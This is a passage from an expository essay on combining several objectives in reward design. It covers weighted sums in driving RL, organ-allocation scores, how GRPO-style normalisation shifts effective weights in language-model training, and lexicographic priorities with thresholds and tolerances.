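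*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a reasonable response to this problem. It treats a designer's reward as evidence of what they want in the scenarios they had in mind, and has the agent plan cautiously in others. In the example, the vehicle would know only that w is between 1/3 and 1/2, and would avoid routes that turn out very badly for some weight in that range.

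Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, to see how researchers had designed their rewards. They studied ten of the papers closely, often by writing to the researchers. Researchers from eight papers described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams had started with a weighted sum and then changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily.

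One of their tests compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to run it, and in seven of those the crash earned the higher reward. In a made-up example, a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses K points for a crash, so a ten-kilometre trip with a crash halfway earns 5 − K. If K is 3, the crash earns 2 points and staying parked earns 0. If K is 105, the crash earns −100, which takes ten completed trips to make up. The reward then breaks even at one crash per 105 kilometres, so in this simple case K is the number of kilometres of driving that a designer would accept in exchange for one crash.

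Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for the same nine rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest reward would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world standards. It is hard to believe that any of the designers would have accepted these trade-offs if they had seen them in kilometres per crash.

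A defender could reply that a small crash penalty helps the agent learn, because too large a penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then a temporary training aid rather than part of the statement of what the designer wants. The findings also concern research prototypes from 2020 and earlier, so they don't show what weights commercial vehicles use.

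The review found other problems that distort weights:

- At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as results, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.
- Terms can overlap. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice, so its real weight is higher than either number suggests.
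- Weights that engineers tune with one learning algorithm and one length of training may not suit another. This also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the reward favours the one they used while tuning.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would make separate weights unnecessary. US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, so reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $116. Using money makes the exchange rates visible and easier to compare with those used in other public decisions. But someone still has to set them, and a person's willingness to pay also depends on how much money they have.

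In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and others, names two consequences in its subtitle, overfitting and invalid task specifications. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites that paper when it describes the process as laborious and error-prone even for experts. It also compares six methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains an agent on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. In tests on simulated robots, it finds diminishing returns from further rounds. It suggests this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients.

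Automation makes tuning faster, but the result still depends on the score used to guide or judge it. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the paper's authors, who rated videos of the trained robots, judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, and they agreed less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task. Another task showed a problem that doesn't depend on their ratings. A robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The same behaviour scored poorly on a separate reward meant to capture human preferences.

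There are still few good ways to check a reward before training on it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and it considers at least one of these checks impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's preferences between patterns of behaviour match a person's. The measure may mislead the designer if the preferences the person gives don't reflect what they really believe.

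### Inferring weights from choices

Researchers can try to infer weights from people's choices instead of asking for them. If a driver maximises a weighted sum and takes A when C is available, then w is at least 0.5. Like a test scenario, each choice gives an inequality, so a finite number of choices usually leaves a range of weights. A choice can also be misleading, because A may have tied with another option.

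Real people are not perfectly consistent, so researchers often assume that they choose the better option more often the larger its lead. One common formula is

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(S_A − S_C)))

Here S is an option's weighted score and β measures how consistently the person follows the scores. For A and C the difference in scores is 16w − 8. If a driver takes A on 73% of days, then β(16w − 8) is about 1. This fits both a fairly consistent driver with β = 1 and w = 0.5625 and an erratic driver with β = 0.25 and w = 0.75. Watching the same driver choose between A and B would help tell which it is, since the consistent driver would take A about 82% of the time and the erratic one about 68%. This works only if the formula is right.

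Choices can't reveal the absolute size of the weights, because doubling both doesn't change any comparison. In the formula, doubling them has the same effect as doubling β. A missing term is a bigger problem. If C has a toll and the model contains only speed and safety, a driver who avoids the toll will seem to care more about speed. Knox and colleagues note that methods for learning rewards have traditionally started with a given list of terms and learned only the weights. A neural network could work without such a list, but then there is no obvious way to check what it has learned without already knowing the right answer.

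A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies the problem of units to language models. If one model rates an answer 3 for helpfulness and another rates it 2 for harmfulness, the numbers have no common unit. The post recommends asking people which answer is better for humanity overall. People then don't have to state an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmfulness, but they still have to trade one off against the other when they compare answers.

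### Choosing among determinate rules for livers

In the liver simulations from the first section, the exchange rate is a single number. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven schemes for offering livers to patients. Some divide the country into districts and others draw circles around the donor's hospital. Two rank most patients by a score:

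Score = urgency − λ × distance

Urgency is usually the MELD score, which is higher for patients who are more likely to die without a transplant. λ is the number of MELD points a patient loses for each nautical mile between them and the donor's hospital. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 35 and is 500 nautical miles away, and another has a score of 28 and is 100 nautical miles away. With λ = 0.01, they score 30 and 27, so the sicker patient gets the first offer. With λ = 0.02, they score 25 and 26, so the nearer patient gets it. If officials measured distance in kilometres, they would have to divide λ by 1.852 to keep the same policy.

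The detailed rules leave little doubt about who is offered each liver. Patients in the most urgent category within 600 nautical miles come before everyone ranked by the score, and waiting time breaks ties. One version rounds distances to the nearest 50 miles so that a trivial difference in location doesn't decide who gets a liver. The researchers ran each policy 20 times on patient and organ records from 2010 and 2011 and averaged the results. The rules and simulations don't determine λ or which scheme to use, and the researchers left both choices to policymakers.

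How a term is measured can matter as much as its weight. The team had developed another urgency score, which uses machine learning to predict whether a patient will die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In simulations under the district policy of the time, using this score instead of MELD reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year.

Several of the same researchers later helped to choose weights for lungs. Papalexopoulos and colleagues observe that committees had usually proposed a few sets of weights, simulated them and tried again, a process that took a decade and well over 30 policy options for kidneys. For lungs, the researchers simulated 10,000 random sets of weights and trained simple models to predict the outcomes of other sets. The committee could then say which outcomes it wanted and let an optimiser find the weights. This is better than arguing about percentages,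 because people understand a death or a long flight better than a 10% weight.

The researchers then plotted waiting-list deaths against the distance lungs travel. As the weight on placement efficiency, which favours nearby patients, fell towards 10%, deaths fell considerably. Below 10%, distances kept growing but deaths fell much less. The committee chose 10%, and the policy took effect on March 9, 2023. The researchers' simulations projected about 20% (62) fewer waiting-list deaths a year, and independent simulations projected about 40% (87) fewer.

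A sharp bend in such a curve is a good place to stop because it is the best choice for a wide range of exchange rates, so people who disagree about how many miles a life is worth can still agree on it. But on a smooth curve, the point where the gains start to look small depends partly on how one draws the axes. The researchers also found diminishing returns at about 10% with two other measures of transport, which suggests that the bend was not just a product of the units. The curve still depended on other value judgments. The committee had asked for equal weights on survival without a transplant and survival after one, and the researchers required that certain inequalities between patient groups not get worse.

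Progress on livers has been slower. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* reports a score that did slightly better in simulation than acuity circles, a policy that gives priority by urgency within circles around the donor's hospital. Deaths over three years fell from 7,771 to 7,679, and the median distance fell from 201 to 186 nautical miles. Because both measures improved, preferring the new score on those two doesn't require an exchange rate between them, although livers for the sickest patients travelled farther.

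In May 2025, members of the liver committee drafted weights and a separate list of the results they wanted, such as patients with a MELD score of 35 or more at the top of the ranking, according to OPTN (2025). The list is much like an engineer's test scenarios and has the same limitation, since many sets of weights could put those patients at the top and still rank the others differently. By July, the federal agency in charge had told the network to pause the work, though not to cancel it, according to a later OPTN (2025) meeting summary.

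## How training departs from the stated weights

A planner that computes a weighted sum applies exactly the weights its engineers gave it, but a system that learns from the same sum may not, because the learning algorithm transforms the rewards before they change the system's behaviour. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which engineers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for correctness and one for brevity.

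### Group-relative policy optimisation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, adjusts these probabilities by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The program scores each answer on every objective and adds the scores, multiplied by their weights, to get a total.
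3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage and within limits on how far one update can go.

Suppose the delivery vehicle learns this way with w = 0.7, and one group contains A, B and C once each. Their totals are 6.6, 4 and 3.4, with a mean of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 1.70. The advantages are 1.14, −0.39 and −0.74, so A becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

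The division in step 3 removes information about how far apart the answers' totals are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each reward worth 0 or 1. If the totals are (0, 1), the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.7071, and the advantages are (−0.7071, 0.7071). Totals of (0, 2) and (1, 2) give the same advantages. Liu and colleagues argue that the model should learn more from (0, 2), where one answer earned both rewards and the other earned neither.

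This changes how strongly GRPO reinforces an answer, but not which answer in the group it favours. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same number, so the relative weights stay as the engineers set them. At w = 0.7, a point of speed is still worth 2.3 points of safety.

Across many groups, though, the division can favour the option with the lower average total. Suppose one road always earns a total of 5, while another earns 6 on six trips in ten and 0 on the other four, for an average of 3.6. If the program compares the roads in pairs, the second road wins 60% of the time, and each win counts for 0.7071 whatever the margin. GRPO then makes the program more likely to choose the second road. Larger groups weaken this effect because their means and standard deviations vary less.

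### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose a variant called GDPO. It carries out step 3 for each reward separately, then multiplies the results by the weights and adds them:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂)/σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch of questions, which keeps the size of updates steady without changing the order of answers in a group. Before this step, totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of (−0.7071, 0.7071), but totals of (0, 2) now give (−1.4142, 1.4142).

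Under GDPO, a one-point gap in a reward with weight w counts for w/σ rather than w, where σ is that reward's standard deviation within a group of sampled answers. The effective trade-off between two rewards therefore changes from group to group. Rescaling scores to the available options causes the same problem, and here the options are the answers the model happened to sample.

Like that rescaling, separate normalisation makes units irrelevant, but it can also make the size of a gap irrelevant. Suppose the vehicle only ever takes A or B, and w = 0.45. The weighted sum is higher for A, 4.6 to 4, because A is five points faster and only three points less safe. After separate normalisation, A's lead in speed and B's lead in safety are equally large, so safety's larger weight decides, and GDPO trains the vehicle to take B. The larger weight also decides whenever a model chooses between just two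 kinds of answer and each is better on one reward.

An example from Liu and colleagues has a similar problem. Two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so all three totals are 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the advantages from the two rewards cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, which is true of each reward taken alone.

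Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train models to describe images. In *BalCapRLa*, they prove that under GRPO an answer's rewards affect its advantage only through their total. They consider this a defect because the optimiser can't distinguish two answers that have the same total but different strengths. But if the weights set the right trade-offs between objectives, two such answers are equally good, and GRPO should treat them alike. The objection is stronger when the weights are rough guesses, as they often are.

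With pass/fail rewards, the effective trade-off between objectives depends on how often the model succeeds at each. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if a share p of the answers pass, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough, the standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so at equal stated weights GDPO gives length about twice as much effective weight as correctness. A wrong but short answer then gets a higher advantage than a correct but long one, whereas under GRPO their advantages would be equal. If all 16 answers are short enough, the length reward has no effect.

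There are still good reasons to normalise separately. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards with very different scales, one for how far a model's sampled answers agree with each other and one for how confident it is in each token. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten. When a reward comes from a model that learned only which of two answers people prefer, the size of the gap between two scores may mean little anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that, for this reason, uses only the rank order of such scores.

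The guide also shows that in TRL, a library for training language models, an engineer can turn on separate normalisation with one setting and leave the weights at, say, 1 for correctness and 0.5 for format. The same weights then set the trade-off between standard deviations of the two rewards instead of between points.

Leaving out the division can also make training fail on one objective. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model to call external software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs were in the correct format with GRPO, 81% with GDPO, and 0% without the division, although the stated weights were the same.

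### Do smaller weights have smaller effects?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight changes behaviour as an engineer would expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, on competition mathematics. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.25.

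They then repeated the test with a conditioned length reward, given only if the answer was also correct. The table shows their results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each cell lists the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of answers over the length limit.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
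| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Before this training, the model answered correctly 55.4% of the time and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers. That share rose more clearly at 0.25, but at least 95% of answers still stayed within the limit.

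Liu and colleagues think this happens because writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one, which leads the model to maximise the length reward first, almost regardless of its weight. Training curves for a smaller model fit this explanation. Under both methods, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

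But the reward itself may explain much of the result. Suppose a long answer is correct with probability p and a short one with probability q. If the weight on length is v, the average reward is p for the long answer and q + v for the short one, so the long answer does better only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than v. At v = 1 that is impossible, and at v = 0.5 it takes a gain of more than 50 percentage points. Few questions probably allow such a gain, so even a perfect learner might hardly respond to a cut in v from 1 to 0.5.

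The condition changes this calculation. A short answer now earns q(1 + v) on average, so the long answer is better if p is more than 1 + v times q. On a hard question that a short answer gets right 10% of the time, a long answer has to be right more than 20% of the time at v = 1, but only more than 12.5% of the time at v = 0.25. Many more questions can meet this test, and lowering the weight adds more of them. The weights probably work better here mainly because the new reward has real trade-offs in the range that Liu and colleagues tested. (This is still not strict priority for correctness, since a short answer can win with a slightly lower chance of being correct.)

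Even so, GDPO's behaviour did not change smoothly with the weights. Almost all of the increase in over-long answers came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and accuracy showed no clear trend. A year's AIME has 30 problems, and with 16 answers to each, one percentage point is about five answers, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

A comparison at equal weights gives better evidence that training can miss the stated objective. With both weights at 1 and no condition, the GDPO model was more accurate than the GRPO model and went over the limit less often. Adding the two average rewards gives 1.53 for GDPO and 1.48 for GRPO. On this test, the GDPO model scored higher on GRPO's reward function, so GRPO had not found the policy that maximizes it.

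*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that, in training with GRPO, lowering the weight on a secondary reward changed when that reward came to dominate training, but not the final result. In the paper's mathematical model, the highest safe weight varies between questions and is zero for some of them, so no single positive weight is safe for all.

A common way around this is to give a reward only when a condition is met. Ye and colleagues reward good writing only if a caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. Hu and colleagues reward fast code only if the program passes every test. In both cases, one objective's value depends on another, as with the trip that has no value if the car crashes.

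### Later methods

CorrGRPO, a method from Hu and colleagues, subtracts the group mean from each answer's total, as GRPO does, but divides the result by a different number. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which depends on how much each reward varies and on how the rewards vary together, so one reward with a large scale can largely determine it. In Hu and colleagues' example with three rewards, a single reward accounts for 91% of the total's variance. CorrGRPO instead uses the correlations between rewards, which do not depend on scale. Unlike GDPO, it leaves the exchange rates within a group at their stated values, but it also changes the overall size of the updates, which can itself affect learning.

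Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards, and CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate at every size. For the largest model, its pass rate was 51.5%, against 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. At the three smaller sizes, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other, so the advantage GDPO had shown in its creators' tests did not carry over. They also report gains in tool calling and in the security of AI agents, but compared CorrGRPO with GDPO only on coding.

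Other methods change the weights during training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that once nearly all answers score well on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which GDPO magnifies to the size of real differences. Their method sets each reward's weight in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean. If half the answers earn one pass/fail reward and 90% earn another, equal stated weights become 0.75 and 0.25. He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a reward changes these weights, though it would not change how a weighted sum ranks the answers.

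The gains were small. On tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 36.27% to 36.35% and GDPO's from 35.58% to 36.62%. Without SAW, GDPO did worse than GRPO. These figures are averages over four evaluations of the trained models, so they don't show how much the results would change if the models were trained again. In a second test, on summaries, the same language model graded the answers during training and afterwards, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader. SAW did about as well as a rival method that adjusts weights using gradients, and it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the rival added at least 159%.

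*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) similarly distinguishes the weights an engineer prescribes from the effective weights, which fall for rewards the model has already mastered. *DVAO* (2026) adapts the weights to each reward's variance. Such adjustments may help temporarily during training, as with a crash penalty that starts small. But if the weights don't return to their stated values by the end of training, the final policy reflects different trade-offs. SAW returns to equal weights only when the rewards have almost stopped varying.

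In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer medical questions and keep the scale of each reward fixed. They measure each reward's mean and standard deviation on the starting model's answers, then use those figures throughout training. If the weights also stayed constant, this would keep the exchange rates between rewards constant, except where extreme scores are capped.

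The researchers' system changes the weights during training. One scheme adjusts them so that every reward contributes equally to the total. The weights oscillated under this scheme, because easy rewards lost weight, the model forgot the behaviour they rewarded, and their weights rose again. A second scheme gives more weight to rewards on which the model is weak or unsafe, and less to rewards that overlap. Senior doctors compared the two on 100 hard questions. They preferred the second scheme's answer on 32 and the first's on 15, with 53 ties. The second scheme also produced 9 severe errors, compared with 21 for the first. The researchers designed both schemes and used the fixed scale in both, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed scale helped.

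### Why trained policies still vary

A trained language model can answer the same question differently each time because it draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues used 0.6 in their mathematics tests. At that temperature, a vehicle that had learned to take A on 90% of trips and C on the rest would take A on about 97.5%. Always taking the most likely route would remove the variation, but it would also fix the route when a coin toss between A and C was intended.

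Training can leave some probability on a worse option even when the weights clearly favour another. With groups of four trips, a vehicle that takes C on 10% of trips will take A on all four in about 66% of groups. The four totals are then equal, all the advantages are zero, and the group has no effect on how often the vehicle takes C. The rarer C becomes, the less often training reduces it further. Engineers also often penalise a model for moving far from its initial behaviour, which preserves some of that behaviour.

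GRPO can also settle on a mixture of answers when the weighted sum has a single best option. *Multi-Reward Hacking* derives this for a simplified model with three kinds of answer. When the second reward is weighted at 0.9 times the first, the trained model gives one kind of answer with probability 0.74 and another with probability 0.26. The randomness here comes from normalising within small groups, and more training would not remove it.

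Separate training runs also differ, because the answers a model samples early affect which answers it samples later. At w = 0.5, for example, training makes B less likely but does not favour A over C, so the final split between them depends on the starting model and on chance. In the tool-calling tests, GDPO runs varied more than GRPO runs in how long the model took to learn the format. Without GDPO's final rescaling step, some runs failed to converge. For mathematics, Liu and colleagues report one result for each setting, so a difference between two weights could be partly due to chance.

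## Strict priority among objectives

Engineers can avoid weights by ranking the objectives. In a lexicographic ordering, an option beats another if it scores higher on the most important objective, and the next objective counts only if they tie on that one. Dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second among words that share the first. The delivery vehicle takes A if speed ranks first, because A's speed of 9 beats B's 4 and C's 1, and it takes C if safety ranks first. B comes second in both cases, so neither ranking selects it.

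A strict priority ordering ranks every pair of options, and two options tie only if they have the same score on every objective. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking, since doubling every speed score leaves the faster of two routes faster. But someone still has to decide the order of the objectives, which the rule doesn't specify. Two objectives can be ordered in only two ways, but five can be ordered in 120.

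Strict priority also works for sequences of decisions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that when rewards are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. All such optimal policies have the same expected return on every objective.

### Why no single number represents the ordering

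In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that when scores can take any value in a range, no function can represent a lexicographic ordering by giving each option a single real number. Suppose a function U did this, giving better routes higher numbers. Let safety come first and take any value from 0 to 10.

1. At each level of safety, compare a route with speed 0 and a route with speed 1. The faster one is better, so U gives it a higher number, and there is a gap between the two numbers.
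2. At any higher level of safety, even the slower route is better than both of these. The gap at the higher level therefore lies entirely above the gap at the lower level, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety has a fraction that no other level shares.
4. One can list all the fractions one after another, but no list can include every number between 0 and 10. There are too few fractions to go round, so U can't exist.

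The proof covers nonlinear functions as well as weighted sums, but not utility functions that use infinitesimals. Rizza describes a large family of these that represent the ordering. For example, a route's score could be safety + ε × speed, where ε is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

With a finite list of options, an ordinary large weight is enough. The formula 10 × safety + speed gives C 91, B 44 and A 19. When both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, this formula writes them side by side as a two-digit number, so speed can only break ties. In general, a weight on safety is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference in speed divided by the smallest nonzero difference in safety. For the three routes, this threshold is 8/3. Adding a route with a speed of 5 and a safety score of 9.001 would raise it to 8,000. On a continuum, differences in safety can be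 arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough.

The same method works for an agent in a known environment with finitely many states and actions, because it has only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may suffice in such cases. But the weight depends on the environment, so a weight that keeps safety first in one town may not do so in another.

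The formula is also easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system for generating scientific ideas, with a reward that it calls lexicographic. The system checks each idea against nine pass/fail criteria, five of them primary. If an idea passes at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the number it passes out of all nine. An idea that passes all nine therefore earns 5, while one that fails two primary criteria and passes the rest earns 7. Counting all nine was meant to give the model more guidance early in training, but the reward, like the conditioned length reward for language models, does not implement strict priority. A reward equal to five times the number of primary passes plus the number of secondary passes would have implemented it.

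### When the most important objective never ties

Under strict priority, small errors in estimating the top objective can determine the choice. Suppose a vehicle that ranks safety above speed must choose between two roads. Both have a true safety score of 9, but one scores 8 for speed and the other 3. The vehicle estimates safety from experience and gets 8.97 for the fast road and 9.02 for the slow one, so it takes the slow road even though the two are equally safe. If the errors are equally likely to favour either road, it will take the slow road half the time, and speed will have no influence on the choice.

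More data doesn't help, because the two estimates get closer to 9 but almost never become equal, and which one is higher still depends on chance. Perfect measurements wouldn't help much either, because two real roads hardly ever have exactly the same accident risk. So in practice, a rule that ranks several objectives often uses only one of them. Engineers usually deal with this by treating some unequal scores as equal.

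### Thresholds

A threshold is a level beyond which further improvement on an objective no longer counts. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the resulting order by capping every score at its threshold, except on the last objective, and then comparing the options lexicographically. With a safety threshold of 3, B and C both count as 3 on safety and A stays at 1. B wins because it is faster than C.

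Any threshold above 1 and up to 4 selects B, which no weights can do. If no route reaches the threshold, the vehicle takes the safest one. The order is complete and transitive because it ranks the scores lexicographically, with safety capped at the threshold. But it can rank a route equal to one that dominates it. At a threshold of 3, a route scoring (4, 3) ties with B, even though B is safer and just as fast. Using the full safety score as a final tie-breaker would fix this.

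The threshold now partly determines the choice, as the weights did before. The vehicle takes B at a threshold of 4 and C at 4.01, so someone has to justify the number chosen.

The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to each trip or to the average. If it applies to expected safety and the vehicle may randomise, the vehicle can do better than B by taking A on three trips in four, chosen at random, and C on the rest. This gives an expected return of (7, 3), which meets the threshold and is faster than B. Most people who ask for a minimum level of safety probably don't mean that three trips in four may fall below it. Strict priority avoids two problems that Shakerinava and colleagues note with maximising one objective subject to a limit on the expected value of another: the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts.

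### Tolerances and cycles

A tolerance sets a limit relative to the best available option. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, arriving within 30 minutes is a threshold, while taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time is a tolerance. A tolerance is useful when nobody knows in advance what level is achievable.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a tolerance to filter actions. In its example, the best action scores 0 on the most important objective and the tolerance is 0.3, so the two actions that score at least −0.3 remain, and the choice between them depends on the next objective. For the delivery vehicle, a tolerance of 5 on safety would keep B and C, and B would win on speed.

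Comparing options in pairs with a tolerance can produce a cycle. Take three new routes, written as (speed, safety) like the others, and a tolerance of 1 on safety:

- X = (1, 10)
- Y = (2, 9.2)
- Z = (3, 8.4)

Y beats X because their safety scores differ by only 0.8 and Y is faster. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because X is safer by 1.6, which exceeds the tolerance. Each route loses to another, so the comparisons are intransitive and no route is best.

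The filter produces a choice, but the cycle can still affect which route is chosen. With all three routes available, the highest safety score is 10, so the filter keeps X and Y, and the vehicle takes Y. If roadworks close X, the highest score is 9.2, so the filter keeps Y and Z, and the vehicle takes Z. Closing a route the vehicle wasn't going to use has changed its choice. Rescaling to the available options had a similar effect on weighted sums.

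Fixed bands avoid the cycle. If the engineers round safety to the nearest whole number, X, Y and Z get 10, 9 and 8, and X wins whichever of the others are available. But rounding oddly treats 8.51 and 9.49 as equal, and 8.49 and 8.51 as different.

### Learning with strict priorities

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that learn such policies by trial and error. One of them stores a separate estimate for each reward, state and action. The estimate, called a Q-value, is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action. The algorithm repeats these steps:

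1. Start with all the actions available in the current state.
2. Find the highest Q-value for the most important reward, and drop every action that is more than a tolerance τ below it.
3. Do the same for the next reward with the actions that remain, and so on down the list.
4. Pick at random among the actions left at the end. Occasionally, and less and less often, pick any action at all in order to explore.
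5. Take the action, observe the rewards and update the Q-values.

When the agent updates its speed estimates, it must not assume that it will later take fast actions that the safety filter would remove. One version of the update therefore includes only future actions that pass the filters for all higher-priority rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. States and actions must be finite, and rewards must be bounded. Either later rewards must be discounted, or every policy must eventually reach a terminal state. The updates must shrink at a suitable rate, which also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in any state, for any of the rewards.

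Taken literally, this last condition rules out exact ties, because a tie would make the smallest difference zero. Without ties, the most important reward would settle every choice and the others would never matter. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the smallest nonzero difference. Skalse and colleagues call it quite strong, since in general nobody can know the upper limit on τ in advance.

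They also give a weaker guarantee for any positive τ. In the long run, the agent's loss on each of the two most important rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is the total loss from giving up τ at every step. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10 points.

Another family of their algorithms adjusts the policy directly, which suits neural networks. It improves the most important objective, then improves the next one while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level it reached. Each more important objective has a multiplier that rises when performance on that objective falls too low. At any moment, the agent therefore learns from a weighted sum, but the algorithm keeps changing the weights to enforce the priorities.

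In tests, Skalse and colleagues had these agents minimise a safety cost first and then maximise reward. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, the version with Q-values earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a grid with dangerous squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward. The other two lexicographic versions were about as safe in the grid as two of the three rival methods and earned more reward.

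In a harder task, agents drove a car through a busy intersection, with a penalty for each collision and a reward for arriving. Under every method, they did about as badly on collisions as an agent that acted at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. This may not be a good way for a car to fail, since an engineer who puts safety first might well want a car that can't avoid collisions to stay parked.

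### Detours and delays

Larger tolerances let an agent give up a little of one objective for a lot of another, but they can fail over a sequence of steps. Tercan and Prabhu show this with a small maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct path takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour takes four and avoids it. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal only when it arrives, and discounting makes a later arrival worth less.

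Suppose the reward is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the direct path is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the detour 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the agent will take the detour only if the tolerance is at least 1.71. Next to the goal, stepping in is worth 10 and bumping into a wall before stepping in is worth 9, so the agent is sure to step in only if the tolerance is below 1. No single tolerance meets both requirements. With a tolerance of 1.71, one more wasted step is always acceptable, so the agent may never reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a suitable tolerance exists only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but engineers usually choose a discount factor close to 1.

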